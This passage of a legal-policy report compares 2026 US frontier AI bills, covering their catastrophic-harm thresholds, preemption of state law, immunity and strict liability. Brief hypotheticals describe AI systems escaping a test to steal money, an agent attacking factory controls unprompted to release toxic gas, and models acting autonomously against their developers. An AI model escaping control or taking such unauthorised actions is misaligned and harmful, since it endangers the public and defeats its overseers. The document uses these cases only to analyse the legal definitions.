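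| | SB 1047 (enrolled) | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act (July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties | "Mass casualties", undefined | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Same as SB 53 |
| Financial threshold | $500 million of damage, except for weapons | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Same, excluding share values |
| Adding up incidents | A series of attacks on infrastructure counts together; otherwise unclear | Single incident only | Single incident only |
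| Cyberattack directed by a human | Counts if it hits critical infrastructure and the model gave precise instructions | Excluded unless the model evades control | Counts if the model gave non-public help with a cyber weapon |
| Other grave harms | Covered by a catch-all | Not covered | Not covered |

The bill requires large developers to publish a framework and hire an auditor every year. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, must also hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to judge whether their precautions are adequate. Violations can bring penalties of up to $1 million a day. The US attorney general can sue for these penalties, as can state attorneys general who opt in to receive reports.

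Under the FRONTIER Act, precautions are adequate if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Negligence law weighs each precaution separately, so the two tests can give different answers. Suppose a model offers $20 billion in benefits and has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $50 billion catastrophe, an expected loss of $500 million. A $10 million safeguard would halve that chance, preventing $250 million of expected loss. Omitting the safeguard would be negligent under Learned Hand's formula because it costs less than the loss it would prevent. But the model could pass the FRONTIER Act's test without it, since the benefits already exceed the risk by $19.5 billion.

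The bill also lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and each renewal requires a new finding by the Secretary. The Secretary can act before anyone is hurt, but only on risks that meet the bill's definition of catastrophic. The reporting duty applies much earlier. A developer would have to report any unauthorised access to its model's weights, or any loss of control, even if nobody is injured, whereas California requires a report only if someone is. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says that the government would see a lot under the bill but could still act only on large events.

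The essay is right about the size limit, but a small event can be evidence of a large risk. If a model escaped from a test and stole $2 million, the Secretary could not rely on that loss to meet the limit. But the Secretary could argue that a model able to do this once could do it on a far larger scale, and that the larger theft was impending. That argument would not be available under a rule that applied only to harm that had already happened.

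### Other federal proposals

Trahan's July bill was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), but it is no longer her latest version. On November 19, she released a summary of an updated bill, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. On December 4, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that she was still talking to Obernolte but that he had not formally signed on to the new version. They call the new version the least prescriptive of three serious frontier AI bills, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. The other two are the SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would create a Commerce Department regulator with the power to block dangerous models.

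Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The definition of harm matters more in a licensing law like this than in a disclosure law. If tests show that a model poses no catastrophic risk but encourages suicidal users, the regulator can refuse approval only if the law lets it consider other serious risks.

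Anthropic, one of the companies that these bills would regulate, wrote its own draft, which Politico published in October 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine developers, who could pay them as long as the payment did not affect the evaluators' independence. An Anthropic spokesperson called these "sensible policies" that the company had promoted since June.

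Anthropic's earlier *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* defined catastrophic risks without a numerical threshold. It covered threats from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from models that cause "significant harm" by acting autonomously against the intentions of their developers and users. One death caused by such a model might have counted as significant harm. The framework concerned what companies should disclose, whereas the leaked draft concerned when the government could stop a product. A company has more reason to want a high and exact threshold for stopping a product than for disclosure.

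The Senate negotiations come closest to SB 1047's original idea. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on talks between John Thune, the Senate majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain unsafe models, and developers could challenge its decisions in federal court.

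The senators had published no text by September 14, and Hashim and colleagues did not include their plan among the three serious bills in December. It is unclear what threshold the senators would use, or whether a victim could sue for a breach. Cruz said he was working on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. If the duty covered only those threats, it would be narrower than SB 53's definition and would exclude even the $2 billion cyberattack.

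The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any of these bills that have not become law by then.

### Arguments over fixing a number

Amendments to SB 53 narrowed and refined its definitions to answer opponents, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. One change folded a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk". Companies can plan more easily around one term than two overlapping ones, and using the same term in every state also saves work. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026), Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presented the July bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of rules.

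Precision matters most where an official can stop a company from selling its product. Under an undefined standard such as "serious harm", a hostile administration could suspend a model over a political dispute by calling its answers harmful. If officials must instead show a risk to more than 50 people through a route listed in the law, a judge can check whether they have done so.

Critics object that the number implies more precision than the evidence can support. The Future of Life Institute's complaint about SB 1047's $500 million figure applies equally to $1 billion. Casualties are no easier to predict, since developers have no test for whether a leaked chemical would injure 45 people or 55. Setting a number also doesn't explain why the government can leave a risk of 50 deaths alone but not a risk of 51.

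A legislature could avoid some of this by defining the dangerous capability rather than the size of the harm. For example, a law could require safeguards on any model that gives non-public help with a nerve agent, whether one person or a thousand might die. Developers can test for that capability directly. This approach works less well for autonomous crime, where the same capability might produce a trivial theft or an enormous one. Without a minimum level of harm, the law could require the full set of precautions for both.

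Neither approach covers a chatbot that worsens a user's depression. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for mandatory outside checks on catastrophic risks and voluntary state schemes for "everyday but serious risks", including chatbots that might steer a teenager toward self-harm. Its reason is that catastrophic risks are too consequential for checks to be optional. That supports the mandatory checks better than the voluntary schemes, because a company whose chatbot is dangerous to teenagers has the least reason to volunteer. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, took a wider view in October. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) says that her six principles address "catastrophic risks and other AI harms".

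### Which proposals would displace state law

A federal law covering only catastrophic harms would not change developers' duties for smaller harms if it left state law in place. The 2026 proposals differ more on whether to preempt state law than on how to define catastrophe.

| Proposal | Latest status | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | June draft; led to the FRONTIER Act | Blocks state laws on AI development for three years |
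| FRONTIER Act, July text | Referred to House committee; Trahan has since revised it | Displaces state rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Summary released November 19 | Keeps stronger state laws |
| MONITOR Act | Announced December 3 | Keeps stronger state laws |
| Anthropic's draft | Leaked in October; Anthropic promised to rewrite its wording on state laws | Overrides some state laws |
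| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks | No published text by September 14 | Would override state AI laws |

Of the drafts with published wording, the June draft went furthest. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, would last three years. The consumer group Public Citizen condemned the draft in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026), noting that it would stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Ordinary negligence law does not regulate AI specifically, so Garcia's kind of claim would probably have survived. But a state could not have required developers to train their chatbots to respond safely to suicidal users. Legal researchers at LawAI considered the draft the best federal attempt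 so far but opposed passing it as written. They wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

The July bill prevents states from imposing new obligations on developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. It expressly preserves laws that apply to everyone and state laws protecting minors from harms such as content promoting self-harm. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, welcomed the bill's "narrower preemption" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

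The first exception, for generally applicable requirements, matters because the bill displaces any state "requirement", and courts can read that word to include tort duties. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on additional state "requirements" for certain medical devices blocked an injured patient's negligence claim. The exception should prevent the same result here, so the family of a chatbot user could still sue in negligence, whether the user was a child or an adult.

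State incident-reporting rules are less well protected. According to the sponsors' summary, the FRONTIER Act would displace state rules on catastrophic risk, but the Act's text refers to "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", including a material failure of a safety measure. Read literally, that wording could stop a state from requiring developers to report suicides among their adult users, even though the federal reporting system would not collect those reports. Families would keep their legal claims but might find it harder to learn that other users had been harmed in the same way.

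The July bill would also remove one remedy for catastrophes by making licensed verification organisations immune from claims for loss resulting from a catastrophic risk of a model they assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. If a verifier approved a model that then destroyed $2 billion of data, the owners could still sue the developer, but they could not recover anything from the verifier, even if it had acted wilfully.

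Anthropic's draft and the Senate talks are harder to judge. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, published by The Next Web in October, reported that the draft would override some state laws, and Anthropic conceded that the wording was "not precise enough". According to Stan, the Senate plan would override state AI laws, a phrase that could cover only statutes such as SB 53 or could also cover negligence suits against AI companies. If it covers those suits, the federal duty would protect people from catastrophes, but a family would lose the claim it has today over harm to a single chatbot user.

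## One threshold, two uses: immunity in Illinois SB 3444 and strict liability in a model bill

State laws such as SB 53 use a harm threshold to decide what developers must plan for and disclose. Two 2026 proposals used similar figures to decide whether victims could recover damages after a disaster, with opposite results. Illinois SB 3444 would have freed developers from liability for carelessness once an AI model had caused the death or serious injury of 100 people. A model bill that the Future of Life Institute drafted for state legislators to introduce would make developers liable for 100 deaths even if they had taken every reasonable precaution.

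### Immunity for the largest harms

SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage to property rights. A frontier model had to cause or materially enable the harm, either through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through conduct with no meaningful human intervention that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or negligence if a human did it.

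Under SB 3444, a developer would not have been liable for critical harm if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published two documents. The first was a safety protocol, which the developer had to follow before releasing the model. The second was a report, published on release, that summarised the developer's test results and its response to any risks it found.

These conditions were easy to meet. For example, a developer had to explain in its protocol whether and how it used outside testers, so it could comply by writing that it used none. The bill did not require anyone to check whether the tests were any good, and it did not make immunity depend on following the protocol after release. A developer did not need the documents for a new model if it could not reasonably foresee that the model would differ materially in capabilities or risk from one it had already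 evaluated in a similar way. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify for immunity by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by giving a federal agency access to its models.

The main effect was to protect developers that had been careless but not reckless. Recklessness usually means knowingly disregarding a serious risk. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, breaks into a factory's controls without anyone telling it to and releases toxic gas. The developer never tested whether the agent would attack industrial equipment, although all its competitors did. That is probably negligent, but it may not be reckless if nobody at the company knew of the danger. The developer could owe $99 million if 99 people suffered serious injuries with damages averaging $1 million each, but it would owe nothing to any of them if 100 people were seriously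 injured.

Defendants normally argue that injuries are minor, but under this bill, once 99 people had proved serious injuries, the developer would have wanted to show that a hundredth person's injury, such as a lingering cough, was serious too. The 99 would have wanted to show that it was not. The bill did not define a serious injury. If the cough got worse after the 99 had sued, they might have lost their claims halfway through the case.

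SB 3444 also lacked SB 53's requirement that the harm arise from a single incident, and it set no time limit. A developer could have argued that 60 injuries in one attack and 40 in another two years later added up to critical harm. Combining incidents helps victims when a threshold creates liability, but under SB 3444 it would have taken their claims away. The bill's limits on how the harm happened would also have had the opposite effect from limits in a liability law, because they would have preserved victims' claims. If a human hacker had directed the agent at the factory, the harm would have fallen outside the bill's definition, and all 100 people could have sued the developer in negligence.

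The immunity covered only developers, so victims could still have sued a business that had carelessly deployed the agent. But the bill gave victims nothing in place of the claims it removed, not even the insurance that the Price-Anderson Act requires for nuclear power.

### OpenAI's support for the bill and its retreat

Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444 in February 2026 and presented it at a subcommittee hearing on April 9. *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026) described it as an initiative of OpenAI. According to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), OpenAI said the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. The company also hoped state laws would shape a national framework. These are reasons for developers to publish safety protocols,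 but they do not explain why publishing one should free a developer from liability for its carelessness.

Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its state and local government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That overstated the immunity, since developers would have stayed liable for recklessness and for anything below the threshold, but it fairly described what would happen to a negligence claim after a catastrophe. Two law professors also criticized the bill to Munis. Gabriel Weil said that developers would get near-total protection in return for meeting a very weak requirement. Anat Lior pointed out that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are typically liable whatever their state of mind, and she expected intent to be very hard to prove in cases involving AI.

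In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444", according to a report by the newsletter Transformer, reprinted in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). She said that OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety, and that the company had said nothing about the safe harbour.

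This explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill's text. SB 3444 made publishing protocols and reports only a condition for immunity, so a developer could have published neither without breaking any rule. Without the safe harbour, almost nothing would have been left of the bill. The only violation it named was a false or misleading certification about an agreement with a federal agency, and it set no penalty for that.

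### SB 3261 and harm to children

Anthropic preferred SB 3261, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. It used SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk and, like New York's original RAISE Act, would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. It also covered harm to a single child. The bill defined a "child safety risk" as a foreseeable risk that a chatbot would behave towards a minor in a way that, if a human did it, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. The definition expressly included self-harm. It applied to chatbots that minors were likely to use and that had at least a million monthly users.

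The text of SB 3261 does not make developers liable for such harm to a child, although Munis reported that the bill would. It would have required large chatbot providers to publish and follow a child protection plan and to report a child's death or bodily injury within 15 days. The attorney general could have sought up to $50,000 from a chatbot provider for each violation, or $1 million from a large frontier developer, but the bill gave an injured child no right to sue. Its ban on unreasonable risk did not cover child safety. A chatbot provider that published a weak plan, followed it and reported a death on time would therefore not have violated the bill, and the child's family would still have had to rely on negligence or other existing law.

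SB 3444 never came to a vote. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows that the Senate extended the bill's deadline three times, then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, the week after Niedermeyer's testimony. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed. According to Transformer, SB 315 began as SB 3261.

### Strict liability in the ARCH Act

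In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute released a model bill that uses similar numbers to increase developers' liability. Under the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, a frontier developer would be strictly liable if its model caused any one of these:

- At least 100 deaths.
- Substantial physical injury or illness to at least 500 people.
- Significant disruption of critical infrastructure.
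- More than $1 billion of damage to property.

Victims would still have to prove that the model caused the harm, but not that it was defective. The developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted unexpectedly.

The ARCH Act counts deaths and injuries separately, while SB 3444 added them together. A disaster that killed 99 people and injured another 499 would fall short of both ARCH Act casualty figures, but its combined toll would have been nearly six times SB 3444's threshold if the injuries were serious. The infrastructure item has no figure, so a court would have to decide whether a day without power at a few hospitals was "significant".

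The ARCH Act also doesn't restrict how the harm comes about. It need not involve a weapon, a crime or a model acting alone. Harm from a human-directed cyberattack would count, as would a death after a conversation with a chatbot. In this respect the act is much broader than SB 3444, SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act, even though its threshold for deaths is high.

If several frontier developers contributed to a model, a victim could recover the full amount from any of them, and the developers would then divide the cost among themselves. A developer that released a model's weights would be strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of those weights or of any model built on them. Businesses that merely use or resell a model would be exempt from the Act, though not from other laws. If the gas leak had killed 100 people, their families would have had to sue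 the business that used the agent under SB 3444, but could have sued the developer under the ARCH Act.

### How separate deaths add up over twelve months

Under the ARCH Act, the 100 deaths can come from a single event or from everything that one developer's models do over any twelve months. The Act counts injuries the same way, and it also adds up property damage over twelve months.

Suppose a developer offers a chatbot, a medical assistant and an agent that runs factory machinery. Between July and the following June, 40 people die by suicide after talking to the chatbot, 35 patients die after the medical assistant recommends the wrong dose, and 25 workers die in factory accidents. The only connection between these people is the company that made the models. Each family can sue without proving carelessness if courts find that the models caused all 100 deaths, but no family could do so if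 the total were 99.

This solves the problem that SB 53's single-incident rule creates for suicides among a chatbot's users. But the threshold isn't adjusted for how many people use the models. A company with a billion users reaches 100 deaths if its models kill one user in ten million, while a company with a million users could cause 90 deaths, a rate 900 times as high, and stay below the threshold.

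The twelve months can begin on any date. Suppose a developer's models cause 30 deaths in the first half of one year, 50 in the second half, 50 in the first half of the next year and 30 in the second. Each calendar year has 80 deaths, but the twelve months from July to June have 100. The family of someone who died on July 1 of the first year might not learn that it had a strict-liability claim until the hundredth death almost a year later.

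Even then, someone would have to count the deaths, which the ARCH Act does not require developers to report. Relatives may not know that an AI model was involved. The first family to sue would also have to prove that the developer's models caused the deaths of 99 other people, and the developer could dispute each one. The Act allows class actions, which would let families share the cost. It gives the right to sue to any person "suffering catastrophic harm", but no one person suffers 100 deaths, so a court would have to read that phrase as covering each victim.

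Claimants would have six years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the injury, so the first family could wait. But states often allow only two or three years for a negligence claim, and the family may have to bring that claim before it knows the final death count. If it settles or loses, it may be unable to sue again over the same death when the threshold is reached. The Act does not address this problem. A legislature could fix it by letting such families reopen their cases and setting up a public register of deaths. The reports on children that SB 3261 would have required could have supplied part of the count.

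### A companion bill for ordinary injuries

The Future of Life Institute published a second model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, for people injured outside a catastrophe. It has no minimum number of casualties. The bill classifies frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, which would settle a question that state courts have not clearly answered. The institute's summary of the bill, *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), accuses the biggest AI companies of taking advantage of this uncertainty.

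Claimants would have to prove that the model was defective because of a manufacturing fault, a bad design or an inadequate warning. In design cases, many courts ask whether the manufacturer could have used a safer design at a reasonable cost, which is close to what they ask in negligence cases. The bill lists factors for courts to consider, including whether a person could have understood what the model was doing and stopped it in time, how well its safeguards resisted misuse, and how thoroughly the developer tested it. A family like Sewell Setzer's could argue that a chatbot was defective because its developer had never tested it on conversations with suicidal teenagers.

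The bill also requires developers to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years. If a developer can't produce the relevant records, the court may infer that they would have hurt the developer's case.

Each model bill has a savings clause that leaves other claims intact, so a state could pass both. After 100 deaths, the families could sue under the ARCH Act and also claim that the model was defective, in case a court found that the model had caused only 98 of them. A family that lost one person could bring a product liability claim without waiting for other deaths. The table applies SB 3444 and both model bills to the same events. It assumes that the developer was careless but not reckless, that it had published the documents specified in SB 3444, and that nothing disrupted critical infrastructure.

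| Event | SB 3444 | ARCH Act | Companion product bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| One death after a chatbot conversation | No immunity | Strict liability only if the developer's models cause at least 99 more deaths within twelve months | Claim if the model was defective |
| Autonomous attack seriously injures 99 people | No immunity | Strict liability only if injuries reach 500 within twelve months | Claim if the model was defective |
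| Same attack seriously injures 100 people | Immunity | Same as for 99 people | Claim if the model was defective |
| Same attack kills 100 people | Immunity | Strict liability | Claim if the model was defective |

### The case for two tiers of liability

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) gives two main reasons for strict liability. It compares frontier AI to blasting or storing explosives, which stay dangerous even when people take precautions. It also argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when they have no access to the evidence inside a developer's laboratory.

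An essay published by LawAI likewise argues that the reasonable care test may be inadequate for the most significant AI risks. A developer that takes every precaution a court would expect does not have to pay for harm its model still causes, so negligence law gives it little reason to invent better safeguards or delay a release. Strict liability makes it pay for that harm too. The essay adds that liability does not require society to agree in advance on how large the risks are. A company can release a model it believes is safe, but it must pay for the resulting harm if it is wrong.

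These are good arguments for strict liability, but they do not explain why it should begin at 100 deaths. A blasting company is strictly liable if it damages one house, because the law treats blasting as dangerous. The ARCH Act declares that developing frontier AI is abnormally dangerous, but it imposes strict liability only when the harm is catastrophic. The family of one victim also has at least as much trouble getting evidence from a laboratory as the families of a hundred. The companion bill addresses missing evidence separately, through its rules on records.

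A better reason for two tiers is that strict liability could be too severe for ordinary injuries. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users may contribute to some deaths that no reasonable precaution would have prevented, and a legislature may not want the developer to pay for all of them. But the ARCH Act makes the developer pay for these deaths once there are 100 within twelve months. A legislature could avoid this by counting deaths together only when they result from the same defect or design decision. Sixty suicides could then be counted together without including deaths from an unrelated factory accident.

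Ramakrishnan prefers negligence for general-purpose models, partly because it takes more account of the benefits that risky activities bring to others. Suppose a model would bring society $20 billion in benefits, including $2 billion for the developer, but would also cause an expected $3 billion in harm that no reasonable precaution could prevent. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to lose $1 billion and so wouldn't release the model, and society would forgo a net gain of $17 billion. Under negligence, the developer could release it. This objection to strict liability is weaker if developers underestimate the risk or overestimate the benefits to others, since negligence would then allow some releases that do more harm than good.

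Strict liability also deters less when a disaster would cost more than the developer could pay. A developer worth $5 billion has no more reason to fear $50 billion of damage than $5 billion. The ARCH Act does not require developers to carry insurance.

The companion bill, SB 2502, would define AI as a product, and it drew different objections when senators discussed it at the April hearing in Illinois. According to Cutinello, Bethany Abbate of the Software and Information Industry Association said that product rules did not suit a technology that constantly changes and responds to what people type. She also said that liability for the ideas AI produces would violate the First Amendment by restricting the public's access to information. The institute's bill partly addresses her first point, because it would require courts to judge a developer by what was technically possible at the time, but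 judges would have to settle the constitutional question.

### Dean Ball's exchange of certification for protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes giving developers immunity in return for better safety practices. A government commission would license private organisations to set standards and audit developers once a year. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that earned a certificate would be immune from tort claims over harm that other people caused by misusing their models.

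This immunity is harder to earn than SB 3444's and easier to lose. An outside private organisation checks the developer's work, and the developer loses protection if it is grossly negligent, reckless or deceitful. The commission could also revoke the licence of an organisation it found careless, and every developer that organisation had certified would lose protection. This would give developers a reason to avoid lenient auditors.

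Ball would also keep developers liable when a model they are using themselves escapes and harms people. SB 3444 would have granted immunity for a model's autonomous crimes if the harm was large enough. The typical case for Ball's protection is a criminal using a model to plan an attack. The protection would not cover the agent that attacked a factory without instructions. A suicide after conversations with a chatbot is harder to classify, since the user may not have misused the chatbot.

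Ball mainly argues that AI will become a basic technology like electricity or the telephone, and people cannot sue a phone company for a fraud that someone else commits over its network. He also challenges a broad duty directly. He thinks foreseeability would not limit liability, because intelligence is involved in everything people do and a developer could foresee almost any misuse. But a developer that could foresee a crime would still be liable in negligence only if it had been careless. Ball replies that judges and juries with no special expertise would decide what counts as careless, and that one bad ruling could set the American industry back by months.

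Ball's own paper weakens his comparison with phone companies. It lists precautions for which only a developer can take primary responsibility, including making models resist attempts to bypass their safeguards and monitoring for illicit requests. A phone company can do much less to stop a fraudulent call. Ball's criticism of the cost of lawsuits is stronger. He reports that about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal vaccine injury programme. But that programme pays people who are injured, while his plan would leave victims of misuse with neither a claim against a certified developer nor a fund to replace it.

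Ball also suggests a variant that would reverse SB 3444. A certified developer would be immune only for harms below a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage or a set number of deaths. Above the threshold, the developer would have either no protection or a presumption that it had taken reasonable care, which the claimant could rebut. If the threshold were 100 deaths and a criminal used a model to kill 99 people, the victims' families could not sue the developer. If a hundredth person died, all the families might be able to sue. The discontinuity remains, but the developer faces more liability for the larger disaster. Ball notes that damages are difficult to estimate without a lawsuit, so a neutral third party would have to measure them first.

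California considered a similar exchange in SB 813. In April 2025 the bill gave developers immunity for harms from certified models (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). By May it offered only a presumption of reasonable care (California Senate Appropriations Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). This is a much smaller benefit, because people who sue for negligence already have to prove carelessness. The bill became law in September 2026 under the title "Independent verification organizations" (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, recommends that compliance with federal rules create neither immunity nor a presumption of reasonable care.

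Ball (2025) offered no immunity in a later draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, which called tort law "better suited than static regulations or licensure" to governing AI. He kept a threshold of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, but used it only to define the risks that the largest developers must publish plans for. People with injuries of any size could still sue under state common law.

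## The AI LEAD Act: a duty covering ordinary injuries

The *AI LEAD Act* is a US Senate bill that would let people sue AI developers in federal court over injuries of any size. Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it on September 29, 2025. It classifies AI systems as products and combines negligence with other parts of product liability law. In *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the law firm Leake & Andersson traces part of the bill to a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts legislation for states.

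The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced. The legislative tracker BillTrack50 showed no further action by June 2026. Peter Welch of Vermont and Angus King of Maine became cosponsors in March, according to PolicyRisk, which listed no votes on the bill as of August.

The general idea of using lawsuits to make AI safer has since gained support. In October, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. That month, Representative Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

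### What counts as harm

The AI LEAD Act lists five kinds of harm:

- Damage to property other than the AI system itself.
- Physical injury, illness or death.
- Financial or reputational injury.
- "Mental or psychological anguish, emotional distress, or distortion of a person's behavior", with the condition that a reasonable person would find it highly offensive.
- Losses that follow from any of these, such as a widow's loss of her husband's companionship.

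The definition has no minimum number of casualties or amount of damage, and the Act has no threshold for computing power, training cost or revenue. The Act covers any software that makes or assists with predictions, recommendations or decisions, even if it uses only a simple statistical model. It would cover the hospital's small dosing model that SB 1047 would have excluded, and perhaps a spreadsheet that a bank uses to score loan applicants.

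The third and fourth items include purely economic loss and emotional distress, which negligence law rarely covers on their own. Under the Act, a minor could sue over severe distress caused by a chatbot's sexualised messages. A shopkeeper who lost a week's sales because a cyberattack shut down a payment processor could perhaps sue too.

The shopkeeper would still have to show that the developer's failure was a "proximate cause" of the loss, meaning one closely enough connected to it for the law to recognise. In *Bank of America v. Miami* (2017), a case about discriminatory lending, the Supreme Court held that a loss can be foreseeable and still too indirect to meet this requirement. Courts could use the same reasoning to reject some of the economic claims that the definition of harm appears to cover.

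### Four routes to liability

A claimant can win by proving any one of four things. The table lists what each requires in addition to harm and proximate cause.

| Route | What the claimant must prove | Carelessness required? | How foreseeability limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless design | A reasonable alternative design would have been safer, unless the design is "manifestly unreasonable" | Yes | The risk must have been foreseeable |
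| Failure to warn | A reasonable warning or instruction would have reduced the risk | Yes | The developer must have known of the risk or had reason to foresee it |
| Express warranty | The system did not match what the developer said about it | No | Only through proximate cause |
| Unreasonably dangerous defect | The system was defective when the developer sold or distributed it | No | The use or misuse must have been reasonably foreseeable |

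In a careless-design claim, the claimant must show that the developer could reasonably have built the system differently, that the change would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the system was not reasonably safe without it. The Act defines design to include training data, testing and "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer cannot escape liability by arguing that nobody designed the model to behave as it did.

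The claimant does not need to show an alternative design if the product's design is manifestly unreasonable. The Act does not define this phrase, but the American Law Institute's restatement of product liability law uses it for products that are very dangerous and of little use, such as an exploding cigar. A companion chatbot trained to discourage children from telling their parents about self-harm might qualify.

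Two other rules help claimants who cannot inspect a model. The court may infer a defect without proof of what went wrong if the accident is a kind that usually results from a defect and other causes do not fully explain it. If a system violates an applicable product safety law, the court must treat it as defective, but only for the risks that the law was meant to reduce. Compliance with such a law counts in the developer's favour but does not decide the case.

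The Act does not require developers to warn about risks that are obvious to ordinary users. It presumes that a risk is not obvious to users under 18, so a developer would struggle to argue that a 14-year-old should have known a chatbot's affection was artificial.

Liability for breach of warranty depends on what the developer claims about its product, so a developer can limit this risk by promising less. If a company advertises that its chatbot always refers suicidal users to a crisis line, and the chatbot fails to do so, a family can sue without showing that the company was careless.

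A developer can be liable for an unreasonably dangerous defect even if it "exercised all possible care". Traditional product law reserves this rule mainly for manufacturing faults, such as one cracked bottle in a million. The rule is harder to apply to AI because chatbot answers are partly random, even though every copy of a model is the same. One user in a million may get a dangerous answer to a question that the chatbot answers safely for everyone else. A court could treat that answer as a manufacturing fault, like the cracked bottle, or as a result of the model's design.

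The choice matters because the Act requires claimants to suggest a safer alternative design only in careless-design claims, and it does not define a "defective condition". A claimant who could not suggest one might therefore bring the same complaint as a defect claim. If courts allowed this, the Act would be closer to general strict liability than its repeated references to reasonable care suggest. The Act excuses the developer from a defect claim only if someone else's substantial, unexpected modification was the sole cause of the harm.

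### An example: a chatbot's advice about a painkiller

Suppose a woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a general-purpose chatbot whether she can also take ibuprofen for back pain. The chatbot wrongly tells her that the combination is safe. Taking both drugs increases the risk of bleeding, and a week later she is in hospital with internal bleeding. Her losses, including two months' wages, come to $60,000.

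The Act imposes a duty on the developer, so she doesn't have to persuade a judge that it owed her one. To prove breach, she might argue that the chatbot should have checked its answer against a database of drug interactions. Suppose users ask 20 million questions about medicines each year, and one in 200,000 leads to an injury like hers. That makes 100 injuries and $6 million in losses a year. If the database check cost $2 million a year and prevented half the injuries, it would avoid $3 million in losses, so a reasonable developer would have included it.

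The developer might reply that the check would make the chatbot refuse harmless questions, or that no reliable database was available when it released the model. The second point could defeat her design claim, because the Act's test applies to the design at the time of sale or distribution. The Act does not specify how this applies to an online service that changes every few weeks. Each update, or even each conversation, might count as a new distribution.

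To prove causation, she must show that she probably would not have taken the ibuprofen if the chatbot had warned her. If her pharmacist had already told her to avoid it and she took it anyway, the developer could argue that another warning would have made no difference. Otherwise, the breach and the injury are closely connected, since an interaction check is meant to prevent this kind of bleeding.

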